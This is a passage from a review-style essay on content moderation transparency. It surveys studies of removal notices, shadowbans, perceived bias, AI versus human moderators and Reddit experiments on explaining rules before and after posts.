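Many of the comments also mix anger at losing the post with anger at not knowing why. One man was furious at losing a post he had spent half an hour on, but he also saw no reason for the removal. Another respondent didn't mind losing the post but wrote that "it's not ok that I didn't get informed". Most comments didn't separate the two complaints so clearly. A survey could do so by asking people to rate the decision and the communication separately. It would also help to ask about trust directly. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues asked whether the removal was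 fair and whether the person would post there again, but someone can think one removal unfair and still trust the moderators.

### Guessing the reason

A folk theory is an explanation of how a system works that users form from their own experience, often with help from news stories and other users. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation on social media. She studied their folk theories, how moderation affected their feelings about the platform, and how they tried to get decisions changed. She concluded that moderation should teach people instead of punishing them.

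On Reddit, many people whose political posts had disappeared without notice decided that the moderators were biased. One wrote that he had been "punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions". Another thought that moderators ignored him because he also posted in "edgy" subreddits. Others pointed out that similar posts were still up, or argued that the community clearly liked their post because it had almost 250 upvotes.

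These guesses may be right. The people who told the Oversight Board that nobody had read their appeals also had a folk theory, and it may be correct. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues had no way to check whether the moderators they heard about were biased. The public logs from political subreddits show how easily someone could wrongly suspect bias. The author who lost a comment for calling himself an idiot might well have blamed the moderators' politics if he never learned about the word filter.

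Researchers could test folk theories about removals in communities that publish their moderation logs, by asking people why they think their posts were removed and comparing their answers with the logs. Earlier research found that most folk theories about Facebook's news feed were flexible, so people who guess wrongly about a removal might also change their minds if they were told the reason.

### Suspected shadowbans

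A shadowban is a hidden limit on how many people see an account or its posts. The author can still post and sees nothing unusual except, perhaps, fewer likes and replies. A dull post or a change in the ranking software can have the same effect, so an author who suspects a shadowban can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

The essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* describes accusations from opposite political sides that platforms quietly suppress content. Republican politicians complained in 2018 after Twitter's search bar briefly stopped suggesting some prominent Republicans' usernames. Black Lives Matter activists have accused TikTok since 2020, when it sharply reduced how often their videos appeared. The companies deny the practice, but many users don't believe them.

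Part of the dispute may be over what "shadowban" means. A company that publicly acknowledges demoting posts, as Meta does, can deny shadowbanning anyone while showing a post to fewer people without telling its author, who would probably call that a shadowban. A silent removal on Reddit in 2019 looked much the same to the author, since the post remained on their profile page but got no replies.

The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes surveys and interviews with users of different races, genders and sexual orientations. Many who believed that a platform had shadowbanned them felt frustrated, had fewer engagements on social media and thought badly of the platform. The researchers recommend that platforms communicate better about the practice. Their results fit the claim that hidden decisions weaken trust, but the distrust may have come first, since people who already distrust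 a platform may be quicker to suspect a shadowban when a post does badly.

### Who reports more removals

If software misjudges some groups' posts more often, as controlled tests suggest, those groups should report more removals. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 adults in the United States whether they had lost social media content or an account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra transgender people, people from racial minorities and conservatives so that they could compare groups.

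| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender (not transgender) | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black participants were more likely than white participants to report losing an account (16% versus 10%), but the difference in reports of losing content wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers then analysed answers from 207 transgender, Black or conservative people about the content that sites had removed. Of the 66 transgender respondents, 14 (21%) described content that a site had removed as "adult" even though it seemed to follow the site's rules. One had posted a shirtless selfie on Tumblr with tape covering the chest. Another said a site had classed videos of cats as sexual. Fourteen of the 70 conservatives (20%) had lost posts that the researchers judged to be clear misinformation,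 much of it about COVID-19. Eleven of the 100 Black respondents had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black people often lost posts that the rules allowed or didn't clearly cover. The researchers couldn't see the posts, so they relied on people's descriptions. They also state that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. A conservative team might have classified some of the removals differently, but several respondents described their own posts in ways that leave little doubt. One man, for example, said he lost a post that said he hated LGBT people.

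The survey can't show how often software was responsible, or whether some groups object more readily to the same treatment. Some evidence suggests that the treatment itself differs. Haimson and colleagues cite a press report that Facebook researchers tested a proposed system for Instagram in 2019 and found that it was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users.

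People also suspected bias against groups they belonged to. All ten people who mentioned bias against conservatives were conservative, and all six who mentioned bias against transgender people were transgender. This could mean that each group sees its own mistreatment most clearly, or that people who get no reason assume the one they already expect. Only a minority mentioned bias. Twenty of the 207 complained that similar posts by other people had stayed up, and a platform could answer them by explaining why the posts were treated differently.

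### Whom people blame, and what they do next

The idea that people often blame a human moderator fits some places better than others. In the second survey by Haimson and colleagues, 200 people had lost content, nearly half of them on Facebook. The platform was responsible in the view of 68%, while 23% named another user who had a moderator's role and 14% weren't sure. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

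Among 360 Reddit users who had received an explanation for a removal, 51% thought a bot had sent it, 20% thought a human moderator had, and the rest didn't know. Whether they thought it came from a bot or a person made no significant difference to how fair they found the removal. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues suggest this is because human moderators often paste in prepared text, so both kinds of message sound the same.

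When a bot removes a post, its author may wrongly assume that a moderator read and disliked it, but still be right to blame the moderators, since they decided what AutoModerator should look for. According to *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, reports from other members are one of the two main ways posts reach Reddit's review queue, so an author who suspects a hostile moderator may have had the post reported by another member instead.

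It is less certain what people do after a removal. In the Reddit survey, 43% said they were likely to post in the same community again and 34% said they were unlikely to. People who had received an explanation were only slightly more willing to return, with a coefficient of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for fairness. Respondents stated these intentions within hours of the removal, and the survey did not measure whether anyone left.

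Some people argue with decisions they don't understand. One respondent politely asked the moderators how to avoid the problem in future, got a one-sentence reply and still didn't understand. Another said he probably wouldn't post there again until he knew what he had done wrong. Most of the evidence for evasion comes from press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite. These describe Black activists on Facebook who replaced words with slang or emojis to get past the software and kept back-up accounts in case they lost their main one.

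A silent removal can also leave trust intact, the opposite of the effect critics describe. If the researchers hadn't written to them, some of the 379 people who hadn't noticed that their posts were removed might never have found out, so they would have had no reason to distrust anyone. But they might have concluded that nobody cared about their post. One respondent, an autistic woman who had asked for advice in a subreddit about disability, was sad that no one would see the post or reply. Such discouragement could lead people to leave a community without complaining.

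### Why moderators keep their reasons to themselves

Moderators' most common argument for secrecy is that anyone who learns exactly what a filter looks for can write around it. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues note that the earlier interview study of AutoModerator concluded that communities shouldn't be fully transparent for this reason. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on six workshops held in June and July 2022 with 33 people who work on moderation or study it. One researcher there explained that companies also fear "bad actors who game their systems".

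A few respondents to the Reddit survey called themselves trolls, and one hoped his "disgusting" post would get some reactions before the moderators found it. If he were promptly notified of its removal, he would know when to try again.

This argument justifies keeping the filter's exact pattern secret, but it is a weaker reason to hide the removal or the rule. "An automatic filter removed your post under rule 4" reveals little about the pattern. A persistent evader could still work it out by deleting words until a post survives. Spammers would also benefit from any confirmation that a filter had caught them, so moderators have some reason to treat new accounts that post only links differently. For most members, silence probably does more harm than an explanation would. The member whose comment AutoModerator removed because "entrenched" contains "tren" could have reported the bad pattern if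 the notice had included it. One of the Meta employees at Blackwell's workshops similarly said that secrecy limits the feedback companies receive.

Workload is the other main reason moderators leave removals unexplained. In 2019, a Reddit moderator who wanted to explain a removal had to comment on the post, label it, send a private message or set up a tool to do it. Volunteers with a long queue may prefer to use that time to remove abuse. Automation doesn't necessarily make them explain less. In larger communities, volunteers offered more explanations and suggestions after the communities adopted moderation bots.

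Moderators may also stay silent to protect themselves. Volunteer moderators on Reddit regularly ask one another for help with attacks, and sometimes just want to vent. An angry author who receives a personal explanation knows whom to attack. A message from an anonymous bot avoids this, and the survey suggests that authors may find it no less fair.

These motives can work against one another over time. Someone who thinks a filter is unjust disguises a word to get past it, moderators notice and become more secretive, and the next person who posts has even less information. Members and moderators each describe their own part in this cycle, but nobody seems to have measured whether or how often it happens.

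### Answering for a tool

Moderators who don't explain decisions still have to deal with complaints about them. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports that AutoModerator saves moderators time and may spare them some mental strain, but that people have to correct its mistakes. Because the tool acts first, a moderator may not see a post until its author complains, and then has to defend or reverse a decision that no person made. If another volunteer wrote the pattern years ago, the moderator may have to work out what it was for.

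Volunteer moderators also have trouble understanding Reddit's decisions. They ask one another what the company's own policies mean, and they may have to answer for removals that its staff made. In *Collective Intelligence Online*, an account of ethnographic work with online communities, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing tools still support moderators poorly.

In a statement about Rules Hub quoted by Stuff, Reddit acknowledges that new users face "unclear removals" and "invisible barriers", such as a minimum account age or a minimum score from other users' votes. These barriers block people who have done nothing wrong, and a good post makes it harder for its author to guess that the account's age was the problem.

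Rules Hub might help with both kinds of opacity. A language model that judges each post could make some of the barriers unnecessary, and moderators could pass on the reasons they find in the tool's logs, such as "this comment insults another member", to the post's author. This helps the author only if moderators do pass the reason on and it is the real one. Language models can produce a convincing reason for a bad decision, and the moderator would then be defending that reason as well as the removal.

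### Volunteers, companies and fair procedure

Someone whose post is removed from a small subreddit can write to the people who run it. On a large platform, they usually have an appeal button. At Blackwell's workshops in 2022, Casey Fiesler, a professor and moderator, described how appeals worked on TikTok. The app had stopped asking people why they were appealing, and TikTok either restored the post or confirmed the violation without naming the rule. Even people who won their appeals didn't learn what TikTok thought they had done wrong, so they couldn't avoid doing it again.

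Reaching a person doesn't guarantee an explanation, as the man who got a one-sentence reply found. Some respondents to the Reddit survey objected that a few unelected volunteer moderators controlled what a great many people could see. People moderated by a company more often complain that they can't reach a person at all.

Suzor, West and colleagues want platforms to tell people more about individual decisions, but they think making whole moderation systems understandable is a bigger challenge. They ask for detailed, large-scale data that researchers, journalists and civil society groups can analyse. Such data could show whether a platform treats one group worse than another, which a notice about a single decision can't. It would probably not help someone who just wants to know what was wrong with their photograph.

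Most workshop participants understood trust as procedural fairness, the judgement that a decision was reached fairly, whatever its outcome. A product manager at Meta said that people don't have to agree with every decision but have to respect how the company made it. This would explain why someone can accept a removal but resent getting no explanation for it. However, the participants were professionals describing what they believed users felt, and many already knew Blackwell, so their agreement that secrecy erodes trust isn't independent evidence that it does.

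Another participant, a senior designer at a game company, had noticed that better detection often doesn't make people think a platform is making better decisions. "You have to work on both," the designer said. If that is right, the lower error rates that Meta reports for its newer systems may do little for its reputation with users. A platform could test this by asking the same users about its decisions before and after it changes its software, without changing its notices.

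## What experiments show about explanations and trust

In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by deciding at random who sees one. Surveys of people whose posts were removed can't isolate it, because moderators choose which removals to explain.

People who argue for transparency often treat four outcomes as one: whether users follow the rules afterwards, whether they keep posting, whether they think the decision was fair, and whether they trust whoever made it. Suppose a birdwatching forum removes a man's photo of his cat and tells him that it accepts only photos of birds. He may find the rule petty and trust the moderators a little less, but never post the cat again because he wants to keep his account. The explanation would look like a success in a study that counted his violations and a failure in one that asked him about trust.

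### Who made the decision

Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a profane or hateful post, followed by a notice saying that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either an employee of the platform with an ordinary name, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice either said only that the post broke the rules, added a link to the community guidelines, or named the offence as profanity or hate speech. Participants rated the decision on seven-point scales. The researchers assigned the versions at random and registered their predictions in advance.

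The researchers predicted that people would find the algorithm less trustworthy, less transparent and less legitimate than the employee. Ratings of trust, legitimacy and fairness did not differ significantly. People rated the algorithm as more transparent, but mainly when the notice gave no reason, with averages of 4.90 for the algorithm and 4.66 for the employee. When the notice named the offence, the averages were 5.26 for the algorithm and 5.33 for the employee. People may assume that a program has applied a fixed rule, whereas a person who gives no reason could have had any motive, though the experiment didn't test this.

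*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) also found that people trusted AI about as much as human moderators. Its 676 participants saw a system classify a post for hate speech or suicidal thoughts, and were told that AI, a person or both had made the decision. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, trust was higher when people thought of machines as accurate and objective, and lower when they thought of them as poor judges of subjective matters. About 225 people saw each kind of moderator, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a slight difference in trust.

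In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) did find that people trusted a moderation decision less when they were told that AI, rather than other users, had made it. They also thought the system less accountable. The researchers built a small social network for sharing photographs of food and told nearly 400 people that they were testing a new product. All the other users were programs. Over two days, participants came across a harassing comment that the site had moderated. Some were told that other users had moderated it, some that AI had, and some were given no source.

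That difference came mostly from comments with ambiguous wording. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that when the harassment was clear, people trusted all three sources about equally. For both clear and ambiguous comments, participants' ratings of fairness, objectivity and their own understanding of the process didn't differ by source.

Gonçalves and colleagues may have found no such loss of trust because of the posts they used. They tested ten messages beforehand and kept the two that were most clearly profane or most clearly hateful, so participants could see for themselves that the algorithm was right. Another possible reason is that they compared AI with a company employee, whom people may trust less than the fellow users in Ozanne and colleagues' comparison.

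If this reading is correct, people's doubt is reasonable, because they doubt software mainly on posts that depend on context, where controlled tests show it makes many of its mistakes. A platform that stopped disclosing its use of AI might gain some trust, but its decisions would not improve.

*Human vs. Machine*, published by Unitary, a company that sells moderation software, summarises a study of what makes people see moderation as legitimate. Whether people agreed with the decision had the largest effect, and seems to matter far more than who made it. People rated algorithms about as legitimate overall as contract workers, because they thought algorithms were more impartial but less trustworthy. They rated a panel of experts highest.

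Gonçalves and colleagues found a similar pattern. Participants rated the outcome 0.92 points fairer when the moderator removed a hateful post instead of a profane one. Those who completely agreed with the offensive post rated its removal about 0.8 points less fair than those who completely disagreed. Ratings differed by 0.02 points depending on whether the moderator was an algorithm or an employee.

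Together, these experiments weaken the claim that automation by itself lowers trust. They are less informative about what happens when a community replaces moderators its members know, because nobody in the experiments had a history with the moderator or expected to encounter it again. Gonçalves and colleagues cite research from 2012 that identified algorithmic moderation tools as a likely cause of falling participation on Wikipedia, and such a decline takes years to appear.

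### What the notice says

The same experiment tested how explanations in removal notices affect trust. The table shows how much explaining the removal of a profane post changed ratings, compared with a notice that gave no reason. Each figure for the employee is the sum of two estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Notice | Who decided | Transparency | Fairness of the outcome | Trust |
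|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the guidelines | Algorithm | +0.04 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Link to the guidelines | Employee | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Names the offence | Algorithm | +0.41 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Names the offence | Employee | +0.74 | +0.17 | +0.16 |

Referring people to the guidelines slightly lowered trust when an algorithm had made the decision, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It made little difference when an employee had made it. A link leaves readers to work out which rule applied, and after an automatic decision they may infer that nobody considered the case. Many platforms send this kind of notice. The link can also mislead, as it did for the Instagram user in Brazil whose breast cancer post was removed.

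Naming the offence made the algorithm's decision seem more transparent but hardly changed how fair people found the decision or how much they trusted the moderator. This is evidence against the claim that a lack of transparency weakens trust.

However, the experiment's design favored the unexplained notice. Participants had just read the offensive post, so the words "hate speech" gave them little new information. Someone who lost a comment over the word "entrenched" would learn far more from a reason, and in the Reddit survey, people rated removals as fairer when the explanation gave them new information. Gonçalves and colleagues also studied onlookers, whose own posts had not been removed, and showed them only correct removals. Critics of opaque moderation worry most about people whose permitted posts are removed by software by mistake, and the experiment included nobody in that position.

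A good explanation of a mistaken removal should probably lower trust. The person who wrote the "entrenched" comment would rightly think less of the filter after learning how it worked. If a platform explained all its decisions honestly and a tenth of them were wrong, trust might fall among the people it had wronged and rise among the others, leaving the average unchanged. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether explanations work. A more useful measure would be whether people who receive explanations get better at telling correct decisions from mistaken ones.

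Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues (2021) found in *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?* that showing who moderated a comment may discourage bystanders from stepping in, because they feel their efforts aren't needed. This could hurt volunteer-run communities, which rely on members to report posts.

### Appeals and a say in the decision

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment that compared several designs for appealing an automated decision with a version that offered no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, the system as more accountable or more trustworthy, or themselves as having more control, even though an appeal, unlike a notice, offers a chance to change the result.

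The written appeals suggest why. Participants disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the purpose of content moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A better appeal form can't resolve a complaint that similar posts by other people are still up.

This result concerns how appeals make people feel, but appeals also correct mistakes. When Facebook restores a wrongly removed photograph after a complaint, the user benefits whether or not the appeal form made them trust Facebook. An appeal button may not improve a platform's reputation, but that is no reason to remove it.

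In the legitimacy study that Unitary summarises, people who rated the algorithm highly often attached conditions, such as being able to appeal to a human. People may value the option to appeal less when a decision has just gone against them and they expect to lose again than when they are judging a system in general.

Participants in Molina and Sundar's experiment responded better when they could influence the system. Those who saw the words the AI had used to classify the post and could add their own trusted the AI as much as a human editor. The researchers attribute the gain in trust to a greater sense of agency.

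Letting users suggest words for the filter is harder on a large platform. If anyone could add words to the list, groups of users could try to get their opponents' vocabulary banned. A company could also invite suggestions, ignore them all, and still gain the extra trust. Molina and Sundar set out to encourage appropriate reliance on AI, and more trust is appropriate only if the system deserves it. Inviting suggestions seems more promising in a small community, where moderators read them and members can see the filter change.

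### What people do after an explanation

What people say about a notice may not predict what they do next. Reddit is convenient for studying behaviour because moderators often explain removals publicly, under the removed post, and researchers can follow what the poster does afterwards.

Three studies of Reddit examined moderation without assigning explanations at random. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed what explanations said and how their recipients later behaved, using a sample of 32 million posts. In a smaller study, described in 2026 by the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor followed about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied onlookers using 85.5 million posts from r/AskReddit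 and r/science.

| Study | People studied | Later rule-breaking | Later posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert | Authors who received an explanation | Fewer removals | Fewer posts |
| UF Warrington | Authors whose posts moderators removed | Fewer violations, especially after an explanation | Posts received more upvotes |
| Jhaver, Rathi and Saha | People who commented in a thread with a public explanation | No significant change | More posts, with a larger share of comments |

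The results for authors who received an explanation are better for a community that wants fewer violations than for one that wants to keep its members. Removals can fall because people learned the rules or because they stopped posting, and only the share of their later posts that moderators removed would show which.

Jhaver, Rathi and Saha suggest that people whose posts are removed find the explanation hard to accept, while onlookers take it as a sign that the community is well run. Hundreds of onlookers may see an explanation addressed to one person, so explanations could increase posting overall even if they discourage the people who receive them.

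The choice of comparison group makes this finding less certain. On r/AskReddit, the researchers matched 4,842 onlookers, who had commented in a thread with an explanation in June 2022, to 146,922 other people with similar habits. Members of the comparison group needed only to have posted in the subreddit at some point in the previous six months, so some may have stopped taking part before June. That would make the onlookers look more active afterwards even if no one had read the explanation. The researchers couldn't see who had read it, and some onlookers may have left the thread before it appeared.

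The effect was also much larger on r/AskReddit than on r/science. Posting frequency, apparently measured in posts per day, rose by 0.45 more among onlookers than in the comparison group on r/AskReddit, and by 0.025 more on r/science. Bots wrote all the explanations on r/AskReddit, and people wrote all those on r/science. The researchers had hoped to compare bots with people, but they couldn't separate that difference from the other differences between the two communities.

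Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, made the comparison with far more data, using 11.8 million public removal explanations from 61,261 subreddits between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the explanations by the name of the account that posted them. Bots posted about 10.2 million, individual moderators posted 1.1 million, and modteam accounts, which a community's moderators share, posted the rest.

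The researchers then estimated the probability that each recipient had withdrawn, meaning they posted far less afterwards. The probability passes one half when posting falls below about a sixth of its earlier level. People who heard from a bot had the lowest average probability, 7 percentage points below those who heard from an individual moderator and 8.5 points below those who heard from a modteam account. Zhou and colleagues call this an "impersonality advantage". In their view, a bot seems to enforce a rule, while a message from a person feels like a judgement of the author. They think modteam accounts do worst because the recipient can't tell whether there is a person to argue with.

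The data can't confirm these motives. More than half of the bots' messages concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of karma (Reddit's score based on other users' votes), compared with about 15% of the messages from individual moderators. Someone whose account is too new can wait and try again, and has nothing to feel ashamed of. This difference in the kinds of violations can't fully explain the gap between bots and people, because the gap also appeared within each kind. But even within one kind, such as harmful content, bots probably catch the obvious cases and leave people the ones that are likely to cause a dispute.

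Zhou and colleagues also report that bots produced the most "compliance", by which they mean that people kept posting and moderators seldom sanctioned them again. A member who learned to escape the filter by misspelling a banned word would count as compliant. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, the earlier Reddit study found that explanations from bots and from volunteers had the same effect on later posting.

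The wording of the explanations was also linked to repeat violations. Messages that reasoned about causes were followed by fewer violations, while longer and more elaborate messages were followed by more, especially after harmful posts. Long justifications may irritate people, as the researchers suggest. But moderators may also write at length mainly to members who have already caused trouble, which would produce the same pattern even if length had no effect.

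Self-selection is also a problem for company programmes. Meta runs a voluntary programme that teaches its rules to people who have broken them. Those who take part are presumably keener to stay out of trouble than those who decline, so a low rate of later violations among them wouldn't show that the teaching works. Meta could measure its effect by offering the programme to a random half of eligible users and comparing everyone who received the offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't.

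### Telling people the rules before they post

A moderator can also explain a rule before anyone breaks it. This is easier to test in a randomised experiment than explaining removals, because nobody has to lose a post without knowing why.

For *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2016) worked with the moderators of r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers. Over 29 days, software randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would have a notice at the top. The notice listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes and abuse. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes its ending, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had the notice, so it couldn't influence their decisions.

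Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of staying up. The notice raised this by about eight percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average. If 100 newcomers' comments became 170 and the share that moderators removed fell from 47.5% to about 39%, removals would rise from about 48 to 66. Matias acknowledges that total removals may have increased. The notice therefore probably improved the discussions and gave the volunteer moderators more work.

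Matias can't say whether the notice changed how people behaved or attracted better-behaved people, because the software recorded only those who commented. Either effect would be useful to a community. He also didn't measure trust, though the extra newcomers suggest that clearly stating strict rules didn't put people off.

Reminders don't work everywhere. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven kinds of message as they entered a simulated social media feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, and others encouraged calm, empathy or reflection. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The notice on r/science described what would happen to comments that broke the rules, and people there knew that moderators would enforce them. This may explain the difference,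 but the experiments also measured different things. The r/science experiment counted people's own violations, while this one measured their reactions to other people's posts.

Reddit has since tested a more specific kind of advance explanation. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024), moderators wrote rules that the software checked while someone was drafting a post. For example, if a title on r/AskReddit didn't end in a question mark, a message appeared and the user couldn't submit the post until they added one. The researchers, two of whom worked at Reddit, randomly switched the feature on for half of 97,616 people who opened the posting page in 33 communities in the summer of 2023, and followed each person for 28 days.

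| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Drafts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

People with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up, an estimated gain of 5.8% (plausible range 0.6% to 11.2%). AutoModerator removed 35% fewer of these people's posts and comments, and other members reported their posts 9% less often. Their posts also attracted 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes, though these gains might shrink if everyone had guidance, because guided posts would compete with one another for attention.

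The feature tests an argument for secrecy, that people who learn what a filter looks for will write around it. Some apparently did. Among people who submitted at least one post, human moderators removed 18% more posts from those with guidance, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people changed a few words to get past the check. Randomisation doesn't protect this comparison, because guidance also affected who submitted a post. Among everyone in the experiment, removals by human moderators were 2.7% higher with guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any increase in human removals from revealing these rules was therefore small compared with the drop in automatic removals, at least in communities that had volunteered to try the feature and could choose which rules to reveal.

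The researchers had also expected people to become more active once more of their posts succeeded, but the number of days on which people visited the community fell by 1.4%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who submitted something, those with guidance were active on more days, but this comparison has the same weakness as the one about removals. Some people may have stayed because a post succeeded, while others may have given up when the software stopped their draft.

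This kind of guidance makes simple rules much less opaque, because authors learn the rule before losing anything. The experiment shows that it helps people follow the rules, but there was no sign that it makes them more attached to the community. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues didn't ask whether people trusted the moderators more. The checks could handle only rules that a pattern can express, such as requiring a question mark. The researchers proposed adding machine learning for rules like "Be kind". That would bring back the problem of software misjudging context, but authors could still rephrase the sentence before posting.

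### Explanations from language models and review by people

The notices that Gonçalves and colleagues tested named only a category, such as hate speech. A language model can write a notice that identifies the sentence that breaks a rule and explains why, and it can answer the poster's questions. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha recommended in 2024 that researchers explore this, partly because volunteer moderators have too little time to explain every removal. Two of their four original subreddits, r/politics and r/technology, had millions of members and posted no public explanations.

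A fluent explanation could raise trust in bad decisions as well as good ones, so an experiment on such explanations would need to include mistaken removals. Researchers could take several hundred removals, have experienced moderators who can see the thread decide which were wrong, and randomly give each poster either a standard notice or one written by a language model. If the new notices help, people whose posts were wrongly removed should appeal more often, and people whose posts broke the rules should appeal less often. If both groups appeal less often, the new notices may just be discouraging appeals.

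Human review needs a similar test, because the words "a person reviewed your appeal" may reassure people whether or not that person considered the appeal carefully. A platform could send some appeals to a reviewer who sees the whole thread and others to a language model, and tell only some users in each group who made the decision. Comparing the accuracy of the decisions would show whether the human reviewers improved them, and comparing users' ratings would show how much of their trust comes from the wording. Every notice would be true, so the platform wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

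In the EU, an experiment on removal explanations couldn't include a group that receives no reason, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give one, but it could compare different kinds of reasons. It should last longer than the 28 days of the Post Guidance experiment. It should also include members who haven't had a post removed, since most members know a community's moderation only from what they see happen to others.
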